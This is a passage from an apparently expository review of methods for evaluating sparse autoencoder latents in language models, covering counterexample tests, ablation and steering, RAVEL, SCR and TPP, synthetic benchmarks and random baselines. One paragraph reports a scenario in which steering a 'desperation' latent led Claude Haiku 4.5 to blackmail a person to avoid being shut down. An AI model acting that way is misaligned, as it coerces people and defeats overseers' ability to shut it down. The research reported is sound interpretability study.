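Some latents barely responded to inserted tokens, so they might still have been tracking reasoning. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro up to 20 of these latents per configuration, along with the texts and tokens that activated them most. Gemini proposed what each latent detected and then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that should activate the latent, and it counted if the activation exceeded half of the latent's maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but should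 not activate the latent, and it counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each kind, and typically needed two rounds.

It classified none of the 248 latents from the 14 main configurations as a genuine reasoning feature, and none of the 126 from the other eight. One latent, for example, fired on instructions that began "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated", but not on a paraphrased solution that divided four bananas between two friends without using "I need" or "I should".

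The banana example is good evidence against the label "reasoning", because it still contains the division. Other counterexamples are less convincing. Working out which tyre is low is arguably simple reasoning, and some of the paraphrases state a conclusion but leave out the steps. The standard is also strict, since a thorough search can find exceptions for almost any latent. A score of zero out of 248 would be stronger evidence if latents for simpler concepts passed the same test.

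Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with the three top-ranked latents in one layer. They added each latent's direction to the activations at twice its maximum strength and measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Without steering, the model scored 26.7% on AIME and 37.9% on GPQA. Steering with the first latent lowered these scores to 20.0% and 13.6%, and steering with the second lowered them to 10.0% and 20.2%. The third latent left the AIME score unchanged and lowered the GPQA score to 33.3%.

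The abstract describes these as "minimal changes", which fits only the third latent. Steering none of the three improved accuracy. Steering two of them lowered GPQA accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that such strong steering disrupted the model's answers in general. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether the latents represent reasoning, and Ma and colleagues themselves don't consider steering a reliable test of it.

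### A wrong label or a bad latent

A label can be wrong even though the latent responds to something real and coherent. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a low label score doesn't distinguish a labelling failure from an SAE failure. Its software shows a researcher three independently generated labels for a latent, three kinds of score and the activating texts. If the texts share a clear pattern that the labels missed, such as a word ending or a topic, the labelling failed. If the texts have nothing in common, or if two latents divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary, the SAE failed. Agreement between the labels is useful evidence, but different language models can miss the same patterns.

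Tests that don't use a label separate the two cases more directly. If people can reliably pick out the intruder from the activating texts, those texts must have something recognisable in common, whether or not the label describes it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether a latent also fires on new texts of the same kind. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the latent.

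Of 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 90%, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were good matches, Tian and colleagues mixed texts that had failed to activate the latent with real activating texts and asked people to rate them without knowing which were which. The raters found 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's activating examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. In these cases the label describes the examples well, but the latent misses many texts that it should fire on. Other latents had low label scores but fired reliably on new texts. Most of these looked interpretable when Tian and colleagues inspected them, so their low scores reflected errors in the automated scoring. Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled, because the rest fired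 too rarely or needed more context, and the latents they tested may be simpler than average.

A latent can also be hard to label because its role is clearer from the network's output than from its input. Paulo and colleagues found one that scored only 0.6 on detection, close to chance, but activating it made the model produce words about reputation.

The "reasoning" latents may also be real features with the wrong labels. For the latent in the tyre example, Gemini generated a narrower label, first-person statements about what the speaker needs to do next. That label is consistent with the latent activating on the tyre text but not on the banana paraphrase. Since Gemini was given these results before it generated its final description, the narrower label would still need a test on new texts. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the network represents reasoning across many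 latents at once, which no test of single latents would detect.

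## Whether changing a feature changes behaviour as predicted

A latent can fire on exactly the texts its label describes and still have no effect on the network's behaviour. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), working at Anthropic, asked a language model for the colour of grass, and two transcoder latents that both seemed to mean "green" became active. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. The two latents fired on similar texts and promoted similar words, so this difference was hard to predict from their labels.

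### Ablation and steering

To ablate a latent, researchers run the network up to the SAE's layer, encode the activation, set the latent's value to zero, decode, and run the remaining layers. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that this amounts to one subtraction from the activation:

$$x' = x - z_i\,d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the latent's value and $d_i$ is its direction. Subtracting from the original activation rather than the SAE's reconstruction leaves the reconstruction error in place, so any change in the output comes from the latent alone. In the earlier three-dimensional example, ablating latent 1 turns the activation $(2, 1, 0)$ into $(0, 1, 0)$.

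Steering adds the direction instead:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,m_i\,d_i$$

The scale $m_i$ is often the latent's highest value on ordinary text, and researchers choose the strength $\alpha$. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the network away from the feature.

Ablation tests whether a latent is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour stops without it. Steering tests whether the latent is sufficient, meaning that activating it produces the behaviour where it would not normally occur. A latent that fails both tests may only be correlated with the behaviour, like the "green" latent that had no effect on the answer about grass.

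Whether changing a feature has the predicted effect depends on which behaviour researchers measure. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, ablating a single French latent in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's production of French but left its comprehension intact.

Ablation can miss a latent that matters if the network has a backup. Suppose either of two latents is enough to make the network answer "Paris". Ablating one at a time doesn't change the answer, so both look unnecessary, although ablating them together would change it. Testing latents in groups solves this only if researchers know which ones to group.

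Steering, by contrast, can produce an effect that the latent never has in normal use. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) note that most conceivable interventions give the network internal values that no input would produce. The later layers were not trained on such values, which may be why strong steering with the "reasoning" latents sometimes pushed accuracy below chance.

Huang and colleagues use interchange interventions, which replace a feature's value with its value on another real input. This keeps the new value realistic, although its combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual. Ablation, which sets a latent to zero, can also create an unusual combination, but the problem is milder because zero is the latent's normal value on most tokens, though perhaps not on the token being tested.

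### RAVEL, SCR and TPP

RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one fact about something without changing the others. Suppose a network is given "Paris is in the country of". Researchers take the latents that seem to carry the country, replace their values at "Paris" with their values at "Tokyo" in another sentence, and let the network continue. The output should now be "Japan". They then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the output should still be "French".

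The cause score is the share of prompts on which the targeted fact changes as intended, and the isolation score is the share on which the other facts stay the same. The overall score is their average. On prompts that the network answers correctly, an intervention that did nothing would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so the baseline overall score is 0.5.

In the original experiments on Llama 2 7B, an SAE scored 0.49 on cities and other entities absent from the training data. The best method, which learned its directions from examples of the desired changes, scored 0.60. Later scores are higher. Karvonen and colleagues choose the latents by training a mask on 7,000 examples. Half the examples reward changing the target, and half reward preserving everything else. On this version of the test, one group of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural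 gradient flow* (2026) scored 0.70 for cause and 0.74 for isolation, or 0.72 overall. Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with a method that learns its own directions instead of taking them from an SAE.

An SAE may score low on RAVEL because the network itself doesn't store two attributes separately. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were among the hardest attributes to separate, and that all five of their supervised methods did poorly on the same pairs.

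Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether zeroing a few latents makes a classifier rely less on an unwanted correlation. Suppose researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations, to distinguish professors from nurses using texts in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The probe will rely partly on gender. The researchers then zero a small number of latents that carry information about gender and check whether the same probe gets better at recognising professions. SCR builds on SHIFT, an earlier method that ablates latents to remove such correlations.

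Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether ablating the latents for one of several classes affects only that class's probe. For example, researchers train a probe for each profession, find the latents most relevant to each, and ablate one group at a time. Ablating the "nurse" latents should make the nurse probe much less accurate without affecting the probes for lawyers and surgeons. If all the probes get worse, the latents for different professions overlap.

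Karvonen and colleagues chose ablation for SCR and TPP because it is stricter than steering. If an SAE has spread a concept over 50 latents, steering a few of them may be enough to change the output, but zeroing a few leaves most of the concept in place. They usually ablated 20 latents. On SCR, most kinds of SAE did worse as their dictionaries grew, probably because larger dictionaries split concepts into more pieces. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved.

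SCR and TPP have an important limitation as tests of behaviour because they use only stored activations and probes, without running the rest of the network. A good score shows that a few latents contain information about gender, but not that the network uses those latents when it writes about a nurse. RAVEL does measure the network's answers. Chanin examined the separate question of how reliably each of the three distinguishes good SAEs from bad ones.

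### Ablating latents for single tokens

The effect of ablating a latent is easier to predict when the latent stands for a single word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues tested such latents at every layer of five language models, in seven combinations of model and SAE family.

In one experiment, researchers selected latents whose direction closely matched the embedding of one token, the vector that represents the token when it enters the network. They ran 4,096 passages of web text through each network they tested and ablated each latent wherever it was active. At those positions, they measured the change in the token's logit, the raw score the network gives it as the next token. They compared each latent with a randomly chosen one of similar activation strength.

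Ablating single-token latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating the controls did in 178 of 208 layers. The last column of the table below shows how often the token roughly kept its rank, meaning its average position in the list of candidate tokens no more than doubled.

| Network | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Latents whose token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
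| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how weak this sense of "necessary" is. The drop was significant in nearly every layer, yet 98% of the latents could be ablated without moving their token far down the ranking. Cho and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, with other latents compensating for the missing one. But they measured the rank from the activation at the ablated layer, before any later layer could respond. The high figure therefore shows that the rest of the activation already favoured the token or that the latent contributed little, not that other latents became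 active to compensate.

The selection method also makes some drop in a token's score likely. In the Gemma models, the same matrix represents tokens at the input and scores them at the output, so subtracting a direction that resembles a token's embedding tends to lower that token's score directly. To test whether this explained the effect, Cho and colleagues used controls that were equally well aligned with an embedding, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

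Ablation lowered the token's logit more in later layers. In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter, which reduces the token's odds by about 2% and 23% if the other logits stay the same. But across the Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B experiments, ablating early latents disturbed the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much as ablating late ones. An early latent may mainly pass on which word the network has just read, and a test that measures only that word's score as the next token would miss most of this role.

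The evidence about SAE families is harder to interpret. The abstract contrasts Gemma Scope and Llama Scope "on the same base model", but the full-depth experiments used Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 derived from it. The difference between the two families could therefore come from the networks rather than the SAEs.

The comparison is cleaner on Gemma 3 1B, where Cho and colleagues tested two families of SAEs. Gemma Scope latents had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers, while latents from BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens, had a significant effect in 18 of 25. The sparsity rule alone doesn't seem to explain such differences, because in a controlled comparison at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU latents, the type that Gemma Scope uses, had a slightly larger effect than TopK ones. A finding that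 a latent is necessary may therefore not hold for another SAE trained on the same network.

### Ablating and steering every match in a toy model

In a toy model, researchers know the true features, so they can check whether finding a feature's direction is enough to predict how changing that feature affects behaviour. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a network to represent 32 features in eight dimensions, and it learned to represent only 22 of them. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and paired each of the 22 features with the latent whose direction was most similar.

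A feature counted as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90. This test compares directions in the decoder and does not measure when the encoder activates the latent.

For the ablation test, Bal gave the network inputs containing only one feature, zeroed the matching latent, and compared the drop in that feature's output with the average change in all the others. For the steering test, he left the feature out of the input and forced the latent on. He applied both tests to a good SAE with four active latents and to a deliberately poor one with 13.

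In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 pairs of features and matching latents (77%) were causally inert. The latent in these pairs never fired in any of 500 samples that contained the feature, so ablating it changed nothing. The abstract wrongly describes this result as "up to 77%" of the features that passed the geometric test. Most of the 17 cannot have passed, because the poor SAE recovered only 11% of features, or two or three out of 22. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed, with a similarity of 0.92.

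Bal later repeated the experiment with stricter control over the software, which produced different trained weights. In the poor SAE, 18 of the 22 features passed, and three of those 18 (17%) had a latent that never fired. In the good SAE, all 22 passed and two (9%) had a latent that never fired, the same as in the first experiment. The repeat gives the better estimate of how often a geometric match fails, though it used one training run of each SAE.

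The two failures in the good SAE had similarities above 0.999. Both occurred because the toy network had stored some features in pairs that pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, and the SAE learned one latent for each pair. If the latent points along $(1, 0)$, a feature at $(1, 0)$ gives it a score of 1 and activates it. A feature at $(-1, 0)$ gives it a score of −1, which the encoder sets to zero. The geometric test ignores the sign, so it counts the latent as a perfect match for both features.

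Steering still worked on the features that ablation could not affect. Setting one of these latents to a negative value raised the missing feature's output 310 times as much as it changed the average other feature. Bal concludes that a latent can be useless for monitoring a feature but effective for steering it. However, the encoder never gives a latent a negative value, so the experiment also shows that steering can succeed even when it does not reflect anything the latent normally does.

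Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, with 83 concepts defined by example prompts. Only seven concepts passed, even at a looser threshold of 0.5, and the latent for one of them never fired. That leaves too few to estimate a rate.

### Predicting effects from the weights

Testing millions of latents by intervention takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance which ones are likely to matter. A latent affects the network only through the weights that act on its direction, and researchers can inspect those weights without running the network on any text.

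In January 2026, Liu and Deng multiplied each latent's direction by the network's unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for every token. The result shows which tokens the latent promotes directly. They classified a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and it affected few other tokens. Around a quarter of the latents in the Gemma 2 SAEs met this standard.

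They then ablated up to 100 semantic latents per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the text that activated it most. For comparison, they ablated another latent from the same layer that was active at the same position but had no coherent set of tokens. The semantic latent had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change in the logit ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic latents and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents.

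These effects are much larger than the averages in the single-token study, partly because Liu and Deng used only the text on which each latent was strongest. Their prediction is also fairly direct, especially in late layers, where little computation remains between the latent and the output. The experiment shows that the weights correctly identify a latent's direct effect on tokens, but it doesn't show how much that effect matters on ordinary text.

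The weights can also reveal roles that have nothing to do with particular words, which a label based on the texts that activate a latent could easily miss. In an attention layer, each token produces a query and a key, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. Liu and Deng calculated how each latent would change the queries and keys in the next layer and picked out those with a specialised role. Ablating latents that shaped queries changed the relevant attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating comparison latents, and the ratio for latents that shaped keys was 9 to 37.

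Goel and colleagues examine which later latents each latent promotes or suppresses. They rank these connections by weight, adjusted for how often the two latents are active together. The connections explained the two "green" latents. The one that changed the answer about grass was connected to latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green". The other was connected to latents for the hexadecimal colour codes that web designers use. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing this second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

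To see whether the connections help more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, in which only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group and scored the position of the correct one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random ranking would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the activating texts. Adding the tokens that each latent directly promotes improved the score slightly, to 0.446. Adding the downstream connections instead improved it to 0.381, and all three kinds of information together gave 0.355.

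In a group of four, that improvement would move the correct latent from an average position of about 2.4 to 2.1. The gain is modest and comes from only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The connections did identify the right latent in one further case. Goel and colleagues tested several candidate latents related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one candidate was connected to latents for acting on desperation rather than just discussing it. Steering with that candidate made the model blackmail the person, and steering with the others had no effect.

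### Whether more interpretable latents steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether latents with clear labels also steer well. If they do, researchers could choose an SAE for control by its interpretability score. The study covered 90 SAEs across three language models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity.

For interpretability, they used detection scores. For steering, they took 100 labelled latents from each SAE and added each latent's direction while the network answered ordinary instructions. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

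$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so an incoherent answer fails even if it mentions cake in every sentence. This guards against counting the damage from excessive steering as success. Wang and colleagues also tried six steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and measured its score on five others.

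More interpretable SAEs were somewhat better for steering. Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for those with about 50 active latents, and was close to zero or slightly negative for those with more than 500.

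Many latents barely steer the network, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the more effective ones. They amplified each latent and measured how much the network's confidence in its top prediction changed, in either direction. Among the latents that caused large changes, they kept the group that steered best. This more than doubled the average steering score in all three language models, to between 0.29 and 0.40 out of 2. The correlation between steering score and interpretability fell to 0.08, which was not statistically significant.

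The study's design may explain part of that fall, because the interpretability score was still based on a sample of all the SAE's latents, while the new steering score was based only on the selected ones. The study also compares whole SAEs with each other, so it does not establish whether a latent with a better label steers better than others in the same SAE. Nor does it compare steering with asking for the concept in the prompt. It shows that a high average label score is a poor basis for choosing an SAE for steering, particularly when researchers can measure the effects of its latents directly.

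## Tests with known answers and random baselines

A label score of 0.9 or a RAVEL score of 0.72 is hard to judge without knowing what a perfect SAE and an SAE that had learned nothing would score. Nobody can find the perfect score for a language model, because nobody has a list of its features. Researchers therefore build artificial activations out of features they have chosen and check whether SAEs find them. To see what an SAE can score without learning, they replace parts of the SAE, or the network it is trained on, with random numbers.

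### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used both known answers and random baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, published in February 2026 and later revised with different figures. For the artificial data in the revised version, they drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

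When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three features out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also found almost none, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on active latents leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. This explanation is a guess, and it is slightly puzzling because the number of active features varied between activations, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adapt to that variation.

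In real networks, some features are much more common than others. The second dataset imitated this: its most common feature appeared in one activation in 16 and its rarest in one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages give every feature equal weight, however rare it is. The most common 9% of features make up about 59% of all feature occurrences in this data, and the most common 43% make up nearly 99%. An SAE that found only the most common features would therefore cover a much larger share of occurrences than of features, but it would not help a researcher looking for a rare feature.

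The data also has more interference than its 32 features per dimension may suggest. Korznikov and colleagues chose that ratio because SAEs for language models often have 32 latents per dimension, but interference also depends on how many features are active at once. If an encoder used the true feature directions and scored each feature by the dot product of its direction with the activation, and every active feature had strength 1, interference would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then score above 1, the score of a typical active feature.

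The same calculation for an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions and 73,728 latents, 160 of them active, gives a standard deviation of 0.26 and only about five such false positives. TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that an SAE can learn the directions despite the crowding. But crowding may contribute more to the poor results of the other three than it would in a language model.

### Features with hierarchy and correlation

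*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only when its parent is, just as "golden retriever" requires "dog". At most one child of each parent can be active at a time. Some features also tend to occur together. The most common features are active hundreds of times as often as the rarest.

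The SAEs in this test have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. To score a latent, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find the true feature whose direction it matches best and compare when the two are active. The score is F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The best average F1 any SAE achieved was about 0.88, which is the score of a latent that fires on 90% of the activations containing its feature (recall) and whose firings are correct 86% of the time (precision). Letting more latents fire at once raised recall but lowered precision, so no setting did well on both. Logistic regressions trained on the true labels reached an F1 of 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain linearly decodable information that SAE training doesn't fully extract.

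Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 scores despite reconstructing poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed the activations best but recovered the true features poorly.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. Matching Pursuit SAEs then reconstructed the activations better but matched the true features less well, because they were using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. The other SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. This is unusually direct evidence that reconstruction can improve for the wrong reason. It would be very hard to get from a language model, where researchers can't vary the overlap or check the features against the true ones.

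Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails this test is unlikely to work on a real network, since every feature in their data is a linear direction, as SAEs assume. This follows only if the test is no harder than a real network in other respects. They estimate that the overlap between features is about what Gemma 2 2B would have if it represented a billion features, but nobody knows how many it represents. The small dictionary also makes latents more likely to mix several features. They accept this and think an SAE should be able to cope with it.

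Tests with known answers also don't settle which kind of SAE is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four kinds on the same benchmark with 20 active latents, TopK came first, with an average cosine similarity to the true features of 0.64, and Matryoshka came last, with 0.31. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK. Even so, a ranking that changes this much between two uses of one benchmark is weak evidence of how SAEs would rank on a language model.

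### Freezing parts of an SAE

For their second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations but prevented some parts from learning. If the usual scores reflect learned features, these restricted SAEs should do much worse than fully trained ones. The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on layer 12 activations of Gemma 2 2B from 500 million tokens of text.

They tried three restrictions. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns when to use them. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent, while the decoder learns what each latent adds when active. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at least 0.8. The table gives the results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160, averaged over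 three seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The abstract reports that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs on labels (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the RAVEL score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The soft-frozen decoder comes closest, but it leaves about 45% more variance unexplained than the trained SAE.

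#### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $f$ is a feature direction at right angles to it, training can move the latent to

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Without training, even the closest of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09. A soft-frozen latent can therefore become substantially aligned with a feature that was nearly orthogonal to its initial direction.

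Korznikov and colleagues support the opposite view with a calculation. The chance that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any starting direction is less than $10^{-315}$, so they conclude that the strong scores must come from clever combinations of nearly random directions. But the calculation only rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, and pointing partly along it may be enough to pass the tests.

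They also tightened the limit to a minimum similarity of 0.95, or about 18 degrees. Explained variance fell to 0.69 and RAVEL to 0.68, while one-latent probing stayed at 0.64. They interpret the small changes in probing and RAVEL as evidence that these tests are insensitive. That seems right for probing, but a comparison with a completely frozen decoder suggests another explanation for RAVEL. With the same kind of random start, the frozen decoder scored 0.43 on explained variance and 0.56 on RAVEL. Allowing 18 degrees of movement recovered about 60% of the lost reconstruction and 75% of the lost RAVEL score, so much of the benefit of training the decoder seems to come from small adjustments.

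The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. This is good evidence that reconstruction improves before the directions have changed much. But it covers only early training, so it doesn't show that the directions stay close to random afterwards.

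#### Tests that ignore the decoder

Probing and label scores depend on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. A frozen-decoder SAE still has a fully trained encoder, so these tests can't detect that its directions are random. In May 2026, Chanin demonstrated this on a Gemma Scope SAE by shuffling the decoder so that each latent had another latent's direction. He also tested an SAE with entirely random weights, adjusted to have the same L0.

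| SAE | Probing, five latents | Label score | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Entirely random | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Shuffling left the probing and label scores unchanged but ruined the score on RAVEL, which uses the decoder to edit the network's activations. The entirely random SAE did worse than the original on all six tests that Chanin ran, but its probing score of 0.74 could still be mistaken for a weak but meaningful result. Its label score was about what a model would get by always answering "no".

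Surprisingly, an encoder can learn interpretable latents while its decoder stays close to random. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE had an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, and its latents included one for words expressing kindness. The frozen encoder is the fairer test of labels, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing scores 0.5.

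The RAVEL results need a similar adjustment. Making no edit scores 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines come close to the trained SAEs at these layers because hardly any method works there.

Across both networks, Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between fully trained and frozen SAEs on each test. The fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for one-latent probing and 20 for RAVEL. With three seeds per SAE, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs were equally good.

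A high score isn't enough to show that an SAE's directions are the network's features, because SAEs with severely restricted directions can also score high. The experiments don't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe the work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each test separately. The gaps would be more informative than the raw scores, provided that readers remember which parts of each baseline are still trained.

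### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on a randomised language model. A random network has learned nothing about language, so a latent found in it can't reflect a learned computation.

They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another they kept the token embeddings and randomised the rest. They also used the models before training. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so the vector carried no information about the token.

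They tested the labels by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether marked tokens activate a latent. They scored the judgements by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the judge ranks a correct example above an incorrect one. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Each result covers 100 latents per SAE.

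#### Why random networks have interpretable latents

A random network still receives real text, and text has structure of its own. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse mixture of features, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer that multiplies this by a random matrix $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The output is a mixture of the same features with the same sparse values but different directions. An SAE can therefore find a latent for the word "nature" in a network that has learned nothing about the word.

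Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks with such steps. SAEs could describe the outputs almost as sparsely for inputs of Gaussian noise as for inputs that were sparse mixtures. Random networks may therefore create some apparent sparsity as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains the results for language models.

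The latents in trained and random networks do differ in what they respond to. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activity equally among eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised networks it stayed lower, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. But high entropy doesn't by itself show that a latent is abstract, because entropy was also high in the control, where the latents had no consistent tokens to respond to.

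#### Replies

The finding led to a debate about how much it counted against SAEs. In the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter summarised replies from the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, among others, as saying that the results were valid but that the automatic labelling method partly explained them. Single-token latents are the easiest kind to label, because "fires on the word 'nature'" is a simple rule for a language model to apply. Many trivial latents can therefore produce a high average score. The entropy results are consistent with this explanation.

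Bricken and colleagues had already used this control in 2023, when they trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token latents and others that fired on recognisable kinds of text, such as code, but could not find sensible interpretations for the latter. Their label scores distinguished the trained model from the random one, as Heap and colleagues also found for small models. Heap and colleagues also cite chess experiments in which Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that the results differ because many useful chess concepts aren't rare in the way words are, so the input alone doesn't provide them.

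The same commenter on LessWrong was not surprised by the result, because in their view SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. The experiment supports the weaker claim that SAEs *can* find interpretable structure that comes only from the data. An average label score doesn't measure how much of the structure in a trained network comes only from the data. Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that SAEs capture nothing more from trained networks.

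### Auditing the benchmarks

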